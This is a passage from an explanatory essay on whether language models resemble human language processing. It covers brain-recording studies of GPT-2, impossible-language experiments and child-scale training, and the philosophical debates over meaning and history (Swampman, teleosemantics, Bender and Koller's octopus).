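| Predictor | Variance explained, experiment 1 | Variance explained, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Adding a fixed meaning for each word | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adding word senses and grammar | 2.7% | 4.3% |
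| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

These percentages are low mainly because the recordings are noisy, so comparing rows is more informative than the size of any one figure. A "fixed meaning" is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way wherever it appears. In a further analysis that chose the best predictors for each voxel separately, the first three features accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained. Unlike a dictionary, a model like GPT-2 combines words in context, but this contributed only a small part of the score.

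The other two sets of recordings don't seem to support Cannell's argument any better. In one, researchers used electrodes on the brain to record five people reading single sentences, and a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the other, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

The datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that recordings with more data per person might show a larger gap between simple features and a language model. Their criticism is therefore strongest against the 100% that Cannell relied on, and weaker against the general idea that models and brains share something. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes another analysis in which specific linguistic properties genuinely contributed. But confounds remain a problem. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models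 During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists word rate, sound volume over time, sentence position and word frequency among the factors that vary together in natural speech, any of which can raise a model's score.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Schrimpf and colleagues had also noticed that models predict brain activity surprisingly well before training, when their connection strengths are still random. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports the same for people listening to an audiobook. Some researchers speculated that the way a model's units connect is alone enough to make its computations brain-like.

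Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position together accounted for at least 98% of the variation in brain activity that an untrained GPT2-XL explained in each experiment with passages. The model adds a marker for each word's position, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations. One of its operations also gives every word a slightly positive total, so longer sentences produce larger sums.

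AlKhamissi and colleagues are more impressed by untrained models. They found that such models scored about half as high as trained ones, even when tested on whole topics that were not used to fit the linear map. Untrained designs that combine words over time did better than those that use only the last word, and they conclude that integrating context is what matters. But one of the successful designs just averaged the words, so such integration can be extremely crude. A network with random connections has learned no English, so whatever part of the score it can reach is not evidence that a trained model processes English as people do.

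Evidence for a real likeness has to come from the difference between trained and untrained models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that trained models scored about twice as high as untrained ones, and in the audiobook study, training improved scores in the same brain regions regardless of architecture.

### Do better models become more like the brain?

If the task determines the solution, models should become more like the brain as they get better at the task. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* cites a finding by Huh and colleagues that the internal structures of more capable models are more similar to one another, as Cannell's principle predicts. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) found that, across 23 models, similarity to the brain rose with model size and rose even more with training on human preferences.

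The effect of model size is hard to interpret, however. A larger model usually represents each word by a longer list of numbers, which gives the linear map more weights to adjust. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that larger models predicted brain activity better even when they were untrained. Once the researchers controlled for the extra weights, larger trained models predicted both fMRI data and reading times worse than smaller ones did.

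AlKhamissi and colleagues studied eight models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each at 34 points in its training. When they used the same number of units from every model to predict brain activity, a model's size no longer reliably indicated how closely it resembled the language network. This resemblance rose early in training, along with scores on grammar tests, and then levelled off, while the models' world knowledge and reasoning (their functional competence) kept improving. Models that predicted text better also resembled the brain more, but this link faded once they predicted text better than people do.

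*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) also reports a plateau, but at a larger model size. Models with 3 billion parameters matched models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 billion were clearly worse. By contrast, *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) cites earlier work in which recent models with more parameters were worse at predicting human reading times. A likely reason is that people slow down at words they don't expect, and a model trained on far more text than anyone has read can predict words that would surprise a person.

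So larger models mostly stop getting closer to the language network, and on some measures they become less like human readers. AlKhamissi and colleagues, using more stringent tests than those of 2021, found that models were still well short of the noise ceiling, the highest score the recordings allow, so the recordings don't explain the plateau. The models could have become more brain-like, but getting better at prediction didn't make them so. This counts against the strong form of Cannell's principle. The task may push any learner towards some features of the human solution, such as a grasp of grammar, without determining the rest.

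The best evidence on Cannell's side comes from an experiment that reduced a model's likeness to the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) took a trained model and trained it further to keep predicting text while getting worse at predicting brain recordings. The resulting models lost linguistic competence, which suggests that whatever makes a model resemble the brain also helps it with language. This is more persuasive than another correlation, but there is a simpler explanation than a shared algorithm. Brains respond to grammar and word meaning, so training a model not to predict brain recordings has to remove or scramble its information about both. Any system would handle language less well without that information, whatever algorithm it used.

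### Has the second conclusion survived?

Even if GPT-3 had matched the brain's language network perfectly, we would have learned little about its ability to reason, since S.A. could still calculate despite severe damage to his language network. This was the basis of Cannell's second conclusion, that GPT-3 is like an isolated piece of cortex and that making it larger would not produce a mind. If so, larger language models should have become more fluent without learning to reason.

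*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of six later models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It uses 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. The models' average score in each domain was between 81% and 85%.

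To find out which artificial neurons a task depends on, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron they calculated

importance = (activity on the first problem − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron.

A neuron scores highly if it responds to the detail that changed and the answer depends on its response. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured how much these sets overlapped. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains.

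They then disabled the neurons important for one task by replacing their activity with their activity from the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on the reasoning tasks. Much like S.A., the models then made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before.

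GPT-2, by contrast, did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, and its neurons showed only a broad division between language and everything else, so comparing it with the brain's language areas was reasonable. The later models, all with fewer parameters than GPT-3, contain something like those areas together with separate machinery for several kinds of reasoning. Scaling them up is therefore not like scaling up the language areas alone.

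The comparison with a brain calls for caution. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains partly by hypothesis, because many of the tasks haven't been tested in a brain scanner. The separation is also incomplete, since the 3.0% overlap between domains is far more than the roughly 0.05% expected from two random selections of 0.1% of a model's neurons. The researchers describe brains and models as converging on one organisation under different pressures, but the models learned from text written by people with such brains, so the two cases aren't fully independent. Even if the resemblance is loose, Cannell's second conclusion still fails, because refuting it only requires that the models have learned to do more than the language areas do.

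Han and colleagues explain this by using Cannell's own principle against him. A model that predicts the next word near the end of a detective novel may have to narrow down the suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. The brain's language areas can leave all of this to the rest of the brain. A language model has no other areas to rely on, and it has to predict text produced by whole human brains. Because its task differs from that of the language areas, we should not expect it to arrive at the same solution.

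Cannell's literal claim was about scaling GPT-3 *by itself*, but later developers also trained their models in other ways and let them produce reasoning before replying. Some of the progress since 2023 must be due to these additions, and nobody can say exactly how far text prediction alone would have gone. The six models had also received extra training to follow instructions. But Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training left a model's circuits largely unchanged, so text prediction probably accounts for much of the division they found.

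In the same discussion, Byrnes gave up the comparison with the language areas but still doubted that scale is enough. He thought that people outperform AI mainly at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out", and that this ability comes from how brains learn rather than how much they store. To find out whether he is right, we have to give models unfamiliar tasks and see whether they learn them, rather than rely on recordings from the language network.

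## Impossible languages and child-sized data: does it matter how language was learned?

A language model learns language very differently from a child, however closely the finished model resembles the brain's language areas. A child learns to talk within a few years from the people around it, while a model adjusts its connections over trillions of words of text. Under the production requirement, this difference matters. Many linguists agree, but most of them are asking whether we can learn anything about human language from language models, not whether the models are intelligent.

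### A child and a model under four questions

In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) describe the difference using four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any animal behaviour: how it develops in the individual, what mechanism produces it, what function it serves and how it evolved.

Their example is a bird that flaps its wings while running up a steep slope. Young birds start flapping early, and it helps them more as their feathers grow. The flapping pushes the bird towards the slope, so that its feet grip. It lets the bird escape predators using much less energy than flying. It evolved in dinosaurs, whose feathers had first kept them warm. Someone could know one of these answers in full without knowing any of the others.

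Applied to language, the questions give roughly these answers:

| Question | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Hears or sees language together with gesture, tone of voice and shared surroundings, and responds from infancy | Processes a store of text, mostly written by adults for adults, and then keeps the same connection strengths until a new version |
| Mechanism | A brain whose output varies with attention, tiredness and what other people are looking at | A network that computes probabilities for the next token |
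| Function | Thought and communication in speech, sign, gesture and sometimes writing | Communication and computation through text |
| Evolution | Tens of thousands of years at the very least, with no fossils to show the steps | Less than a century of computer science and deliberate design |

Cuskley and colleagues find that language models and humans share no evolutionary history and don't overlap in development or mechanism. The likeness is therefore only functional, and limited even there. Of the world's 7,168 living languages, only 4,178 have a writing system, and no sign language has a widely used one. In conversation, people notice a delay of about half a second, talk over each other and clear up misunderstandings mid-sentence. Babies' babbling leads their caregivers to speak more simply, and children learn little language from radio or television, which can't respond to them.

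Under the functional criterion, function is the only one of the four that counts, even though "purely functional" sounds dismissive. Cuskley and colleagues compare studying a language model to learn about human language with studying a Cessna to learn how birds fly. The comparison is a fair warning to linguists, but a Cessna does fly, like the airliner in the earlier example, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that machines can't be intelligent.

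They also accept that the success of language models contradicts one old claim, that nothing could learn anything like language without built-in equipment specifically for it. They add that this doesn't show whether humans have such equipment.

### The charge about impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children do have such equipment, which he calls universal grammar. It is supposed to limit the languages a child can acquire. The usual evidence is that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, not on counting words. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" would be a simpler rule, but it produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists call a language *impossible* if it breaks restrictions of this kind, such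 as a language that negates every sentence by adding a word after the third word.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote in their *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the programs lack whatever steers children towards some grammars rather than others, and we can infer little from the programs' success about how children learn language.

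When the essay appeared, there was hardly any evidence for or against its claim. According to Kallini and her colleagues, who later tested it, Chomsky and his allies cited only one experiment, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020). In that experiment, recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, learned to make verbs agree with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

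### Training GPT-2 on scrambled English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made each impossible language by applying a fixed procedure to every sentence in a body of English text. The table shows what some of the procedures would do to "They clean his very messy rooms". It uses whole words for simplicity, though the researchers scrambled tokens in most of the languages.

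| Language | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | very They rooms his clean messy |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | messy clean They rooms very his |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three | his They clean rooms very messy |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other word first, then the rest | They his messy clean very rooms |
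| Partial reverse | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | They clean his R rooms messy very |
| Full reverse | Place the marker, then reverse the whole sentence | rooms messy very R his clean They |
| Hop | Put the plural marker, P, four words after the verb | They clean his very messy rooms P |

Each group of languages had a control close to ordinary English. In the control for the Hop languages, for instance, the marker came right after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy rooms".

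The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times from different random starting points. At intervals they measured *perplexity* on new sentences in the same language. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p*ₙ*, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p*ₙ*))^(1/*n*).

If a model assigns the three words in a sequence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

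The models learned the English-like languages best, reaching lower perplexities in fewer steps. The differences were clear after about 500 training steps. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. In a second experiment, the models trained on the natural marker rule responded more strongly to sentences that broke it than the models trained on counting rules did. But a third experiment, which examined the models' internals, showed that they had developed orderly, modular solutions to the counting rules too. So GPT-2 can learn to count four words from a verb, though less easily than it learns to mark the verb itself.

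### What makes a language hard for a model?

In their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell object that the languages that were hard for GPT-2 to learn are just more complex or random. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle has a different order for every sentence length, so learning it is like learning many languages at once. They say GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

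A little probability theory shows where this objection works. Apart from the random shuffle, all these procedures are reversible, so someone who knew the rule could recover the original sentence. A reversible rule gives each sentence a new form but leaves its probability unchanged. For full reversal, this follows from the fact that we can calculate the probability of a three-word sentence from either end:

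P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c).

An ideal predictor that knew the rule would therefore reach the same perplexity on a reversible language as on English. The random shuffle destroys information, which makes it harder for any learner, not just GPT-2. But when GPT-2 does worse on a reversible language, the reason must be something about how GPT-2 learns. Researchers call this an *inductive bias*, a learner's preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data.

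Kallini and colleagues suspect that one such bias is towards *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this property, and shuffling disrupts it. This is a real similarity between models and human languages, but not the one Chomsky had in mind. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the experiments don't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the Hop languages, for example, placing a marker right after a verb takes no more knowledge of phrases than placing it four words later, so a bias towards the first rule could just be a bias towards short distances.

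### The same test in nine languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with English and eight other languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, which gave 54 pairs of a natural language and an impossible version. For each pair, they compared the average perplexity on the two versions over the course of training.

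The natural language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 pairs, where chance would give 27 on average. In most pairs, the two curves almost coincided. Perplexity also varied more between natural languages than between a language and its scrambled versions. Russian and Italian, scrambled or not, were harder than any version of the other seven languages. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 doesn't separate possible languages from impossible ones.

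They list several technical differences that might explain why their results differ from those of Kallini and colleagues. They trained on Wikipedia, while Kallini and colleagues used text chosen to resemble what children hear. They split text into whole words, while the earlier study used pieces of words. They also left out the "warmup", a period at the start of training when the size of the adjustments gradually increases. As they say, a method for drawing conclusions about the human mind shouldn't produce opposite results depending on settings like these.

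The choice of procedures probably matters as well. GPT-2 failed to prefer the natural language in seven of nine cases both for full reversal and for a procedure that only swaps the first and third words of a sentence. Full reversal keeps neighbouring words together, and the swap leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so neither should be very difficult for a learner biased toward short distances. For the other four procedures, the results went in the expected direction in 24 of 36 cases. This explanation is tentative, because such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results.

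Counting pairs also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. The reported computing time, about 81 hours at roughly an hour per model, allows for only one training run on each of the 81 sets of text. Where two curves nearly coincide, a second run might well have reversed their order.

A later experiment again supports the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final average prediction error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.81 on a reversed version, and 1.63 on a version whose negation rule depended on parity. This experiment also trained each model only once. The large gap for reversal is hard to reconcile with the near-identical curves in the study of nine languages.

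On this evidence, "equal facility" is too strong, because some reversible scrambles of English are consistently harder for GPT-2 to learn than English itself. But nobody has shown that it avoids the same languages that children do. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose using such mismatches to improve the models. For example, many models have perfect access to long stretches of earlier text, which people don't. If limiting that memory made a model better at separating possible from impossible languages, that would be some evidence that limited memory helps shape human grammar.

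### Can a system trained on strings learn structure?

Biolinguists also have arguments against language models beyond these experiments. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) define human language as a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, whether or not anyone speaks them aloud. They argue that language models only analyse strings of words that people have already produced. Children need very little input, and some of the structures they use at certain stages never occur in the speech of the adults around them. Bolhuis and colleagues also compare the brain's power use of about 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one data centre reportedly needed to run 100,000 chips. They conclude that language models are "useless for linguistics".

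Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued the opposite in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, and the paper by Bolhuis and colleagues was one of about 25 published responses. In their 2026 reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald say that many critics attack a "String Statistics Strawman". The critics reason that language has structure, that models learn from strings, and that counting strings is known to be inadequate for grammar. Chomsky established the last point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that simple word-sequence statistics could not distinguish from an ungrammatical one. But it doesn't follow that a system trained on strings can represent only strings, just as it doesn't follow that children, who learn from sound waves, can represent only sounds.

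This repeats the redescription fallacy described at the start, and experiments confirm that it is a mistake. In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, but the networks learned the wrong rule, one based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the right rule, which is based on hierarchical structure. So what a network learns from strings depends on the network and the task.

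Futrell and Mahowald also argue that we can learn from a model even if it can learn impossible languages. People may be able to learn them too. In an experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003), volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which showed that a network including Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, responded differently to the impossible rules.

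Both are right about the experiment. The volunteers seem to have learned the impossible rules, but not in the way they learned real ones. So the limit Chomsky describes applies to the brain's language system and not to the whole person, who can treat a counting rule as a puzzle. A language model has to do much more than the brain's language areas do, as the earlier comparison showed. If it can learn counting rules as well as grammar, it differs in that respect from the human language system, but not necessarily from a human being.

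Part of the disagreement is about what "language" means. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, takes the opposite extreme from Bolhuis and colleagues. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as everything people say and write, and considers it irrelevant whether a model's understanding is like ours. Language models obviously model language by his definition and almost certainly don't by the biolinguistic one, but we can't learn what a model can do from either definition.

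Futrell and Mahowald take a more moderate view than either. They think the models show that the biases needed to learn a language can be soft preferences, some of which are also useful for other tasks, rather than strict rules specific to grammar. They don't think that models replace linguistic theories or disprove innate biases. They are not neutral judges of the experiments because they co-wrote the paper with Kallini, which they disclose.

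### Ten million words by the age of two

The difference in the amount of data is much less controversial. According to Cuskley and colleagues, a child encounters at most 10 million words in the first two years, and perhaps 100 million by the age of 10 to 12. A large model trained on 10 trillion words would receive 100,000 times the older child's total.

The amounts of data that children and networks learn from are hard to compare directly. Children also see, touch and hear the things people talk about, and nobody knows how to measure how much this helps. If Chomsky is right about universal grammar, children begin with knowledge that took evolution a very long time to build, while a network begins with random connections. His theory would therefore explain why children need so little data, but it would also make the comparison unfair to the network.

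We can remove the difference in word counts by training models on as little language as a child gets. Researchers do this in the BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023. In its first year, one track allowed 10 million words of English and another allowed 100 million, including speech addressed to children. A third allowed 100 million words plus unlimited material such as music and images. The challenge drew 31 entries, and the winning model handled complex syntax better than BabyBERTa, an earlier model trained only on speech to children, which had performed about as well as much larger models.

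Cuskley and colleagues report that even the most impressive of these models could not produce or understand basic questions, which children can do by age two. They also could not write the open-ended text that made larger models famous.

The challenge limited the amount of text but not how often a model could go through it. A hundred passes over 10 million words amount to a billion words of practice, a hundred times what a two-year-old would have heard. Repetition adds no new sentences, so these models still show how much grammar is available in 10 million words, though not that a child could extract it in the same way.

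Small models are useful for testing the origin objection mainly because researchers know exactly what they were trained on. A model trained on only 100 million known words is much less likely to have seen the answers in training, so its grasp of syntax is good evidence that text alone can teach a good deal of grammar. But the abilities that lead people to call models intelligent, such as mathematics and programming, appear in models with far more training, and results from small models can't show that those larger models didn't see the answers.

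Some researchers have tried to match the kind of data as well as the amount. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on audio and video recordings of one infant's everyday experience. It learned to connect words with objects and could recognise a ball it had never seen before. This is far short of holding a conversation, but the network learned its words from the same sort of experience as the child did.

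### From linguistics to intelligence

If the critics are right that language models need far more data than children do, learn impossible languages and develop nothing like a child, then the models are poor explanations of how people acquire language. Concluding that they aren't intelligent requires the further premise that a system can't be, or is unlikely to be, intelligent unless it acquired language roughly as children do.

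Most of the linguists in this dispute don't defend this premise, because they don't need it. Cuskley and colleagues argue about what counts as evidence in the study of human language, and Bolhuis and colleagues argue about what is useful to linguistics. The premise isn't obviously true either. An adult who learns Latin from tables of verb endings learns very differently from a Roman child, and we wouldn't think her less intelligent for it. A defender could reply that she had already learned one language in the normal way, but would then have to explain why her intelligence depends on that first language.

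Chomsky and colleagues argue that explanation is "the mark of true intelligence", and that explaining something means saying what could not be the case as well as what is. In their view, human minds can do this because they are limited, both in the grammars they can learn and in the explanations they can rationally consider. A machine learning system, they say, has no such limits and can learn equally well that the earth is flat or that it is round.

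This is partly right, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, and a learner can't generalise unless it is biased towards some of them. But language models do generalise to new sentences, so they must have some biases, and the experiments with scrambled English reveal a few of them. The argument excludes models only if intelligence requires the same biases that humans have, and the essay gives no reason to believe that. A learner can also learn a false theory and still be able to tell that it is false, as a historian can with Ptolemy's astronomy. Many people have even believed false theories, such as that the earth is flat.

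The essay's linguistic example is about what a model can do, so we can test it. Chomsky and colleagues predicted that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, but they reported no test. Other critics asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, who weren't sure of the answer, tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic. It gave the intended answer and pointed out an ambiguity in the question. They caution against judging models by single prompts, but this is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what a model can do.

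An older premise connects language with having a mind. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to reply appropriately to whatever is said to it, as even the least intelligent people can. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) explains how Chomsky developed this into the *creative aspect of language use*: people's speech is unlimited in variety and appropriate to the situation, but the situation doesn't cause it. Carchidi argues that language models don't use language creatively in this sense.

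Descartes's test is about how a speaker uses language, not how they learned it, so it can't support the production requirement. It is close to Turing's game, and a machine that replied appropriately to everything would pass. The condition that nothing in the situation causes the words is harder to apply, because we can't observe whether it holds even in people. Carchidi himself says that in Chomsky's framework the creative aspect no longer serves as a test for other minds.

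A better premise would be that intelligence is partly the ability to learn a lot from a little. Chomsky and colleagues hint at this when they praise the mind for working with "small amounts of information". This premise would make the enormous training sets directly relevant, since a system that needs a million years' worth of words to learn what a child learns in ten would be a poor learner. But a machine could satisfy it by learning efficiently, even if it didn't learn as a child does. The size of the training set also shows only how efficiently a network with random connections learns its first language, whereas Byrnes was concerned with how efficiently the finished model learns an unfamiliar task.

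## Swampman, aliens and mimics: does history matter?

On the constitutive reading of the origin objection, having the right past is part of being intelligent. This looks arbitrary without a theory of why the past matters. Philosophers have such theories about meaning, the property that makes a thought or word *about* something, and they often test them on an imaginary man with no past.

### A man with no past

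In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends and write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them. Nor could he mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he had not learned the word in connection with houses. Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts. Hardly anyone would say that Swampman remembers Davidson's past, but it is controversial to claim that he has no thoughts at all, even about a cup of coffee in front of him.

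Davidson added that he was not ruling out thought in things that people build or that arise by accident. Swampman only needs time to acquire a history that connects his words with the world. So even if Davidson is right, a machine with such a history could think.

### What a mental state is for

Ruth Millikan developed a theory on which Swampman's lack of a past matters even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains its starting point, the biological idea of a function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because natural selection kept hearts for pumping. A diseased heart still has that function even if it can no longer perform it. Millikan and others think meaning works similarly, and that a belief can be false in roughly the way a heart can fail.

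Simpler theories have trouble explaining error. If a thought is about whatever causes it, someone who mistakes crumpled paper for a cat would be thinking, correctly, about "cats or crumpled paper".

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan determines what the inner state behind this behaviour means by looking at the prey-catching system that uses it. That system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "frog food", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. For the same reason, a beaver's tail slap means danger even when it is a false alarm.

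Natural selection did not preserve any of Swampman's parts for what they do, so by Millikan's theory the parts have no functions and his brain states have no meaning. Many people find this hard to believe, and defenders of such theories have two main replies.

Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman has beliefs by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of his old car. The replica's fuel gauge doesn't move with the level of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we want to call it broken. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we attribute beliefs to Swampman. Others compare meaning with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone in 1700 would have called it that. If meaning is by nature historical, our first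 reaction to Swampman is no more reliable than their judgment about the liquid.

The comparison with water is a fair defence, but it means the theory has to succeed on other grounds, such as giving sensible results for ordinary creatures, and it doesn't always do so. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind animals in which a mutation produces an inner state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer predators this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a predator, and would walk up to a group of them if someone planted a red flag there.

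Millikan's theory is about what Swampman's states mean, so even if it is right, it doesn't limit what he can do. As a perfect copy, he could repair a car or write out a proof within minutes of leaving the swamp. The car would start even if he had no thoughts about it, so the repair would still show competence. Swampman therefore has general intelligence in the sense of broad and deep competence, whatever we decide about his understanding.

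Consciousness is a harder problem for these theories. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably *seems* to him that he is seeing something red. That looks like a state with meaning, which these theories imply he can't have. Dretske accepted that, on his theory, Swampman isn't conscious.

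### Training as selection

A language model has no human childhood, but unlike Swampman it has a history, because its connection strengths come from a long training process that kept what worked. Theories like Millikan's don't require biological evolution, and their defenders have also appealed to learning, conditioning and selection among connections in the brain. *Making AI Intelligible* extends this approach to AI systems, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection.

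One objection is that the selection has to be mindless, because these theories are meant to explain how meaning arises from things that have none, while developers choose their training goals deliberately. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the origin of all meaning by studying chatbots. It is a weaker reason to deny that a chatbot's states mean anything, since people also bred sheepdogs deliberately, and we still think a sheepdog's perceptions of sheep are about sheep.

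It is harder to say what training selects *for*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives different answers for different stages. In pretraining, the first stage, feedback depends only on whether the model predicted the next token, so if the training text is false, the model does better by predicting the falsehood. Later training on people's judgements tends to penalise answers for being false or incoherent.

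Suppose an internal state leads a model to answer "Sacramento" when someone asks for the capital of California. Pretraining strengthened that state because people write "Sacramento" in such contexts. By Millikan's reasoning, its function after pretraining is arguably to predict words. If later training strengthens it because the answer is true, it also gains the function of matching a fact about California.

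In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly argue that some language models, especially those trained on human feedback, have the kind of history that connects internal states to the world. They think cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. They don't claim that such models understand anything.

The argument depends on how good the feedback is. People can penalise only the falsehoods they notice, so their ratings partly select for answers that look true. But this is a criticism of a particular training method. Anyone who thinks meaning depends partly on history has to examine the model's own history, and can't reject the model merely because that history isn't human.

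### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument, about what anyone could learn from text alone. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes their thought experiment. An intelligent octopus intercepts the undersea signals that two people on land use to write to each other. It learns the patterns well enough to send messages of its own, which the people think come from a human, but it has never seen anything they write about. Bender and Koller hold that more complicated requests would necessarily expose it. For instance, one of the people might describe an emergency and ask how to make a tool from whatever is lying on the beach.

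They also have a definition of meaning, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) sets out as

M ⊆ E × I.

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things a speaker might intend to communicate, and M is a set of pairs, each matching an expression with an intention. The octopus receives the expressions but never the intentions that go with them. By this definition, a system that deals only with the form of language cannot understand it, however well it answers.

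The prediction that the octopus will fail is more useful than the definition, because we can test it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They showed it grids of 0s containing a single 1, including a few examples labelled with the direction of the 1. Even when the examples covered only north and east, GPT-3 could correctly label south and west. Text had apparently taught it how the directions relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to connect all of them to the grid. The octopus might work out much of the structure of life on land from the messages alone, but it would still need something outside the messages to connect that structure to coconuts or rope.

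*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) rejects Bender and Koller's conclusion and argues instead that the problem with the octopus in their example is that it has no reason to reply to anyone. A language model likewise writes only when someone prompts it, and that person usually supplies the purpose. People do differ from simple text predictors in this way, but the difference concerns motives more than meaning.

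### Ants, Luke and Peano

If meaning can depend on history, a model's words may be connected to the world by something other than the model's own experience. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A logic student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

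Luke has never met Peano. He knows the name from one mistaken article, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. So neither experience nor accurate belief can connect his word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, argue that the word refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false when they call an elm a beech, because they rely on others who know the difference.

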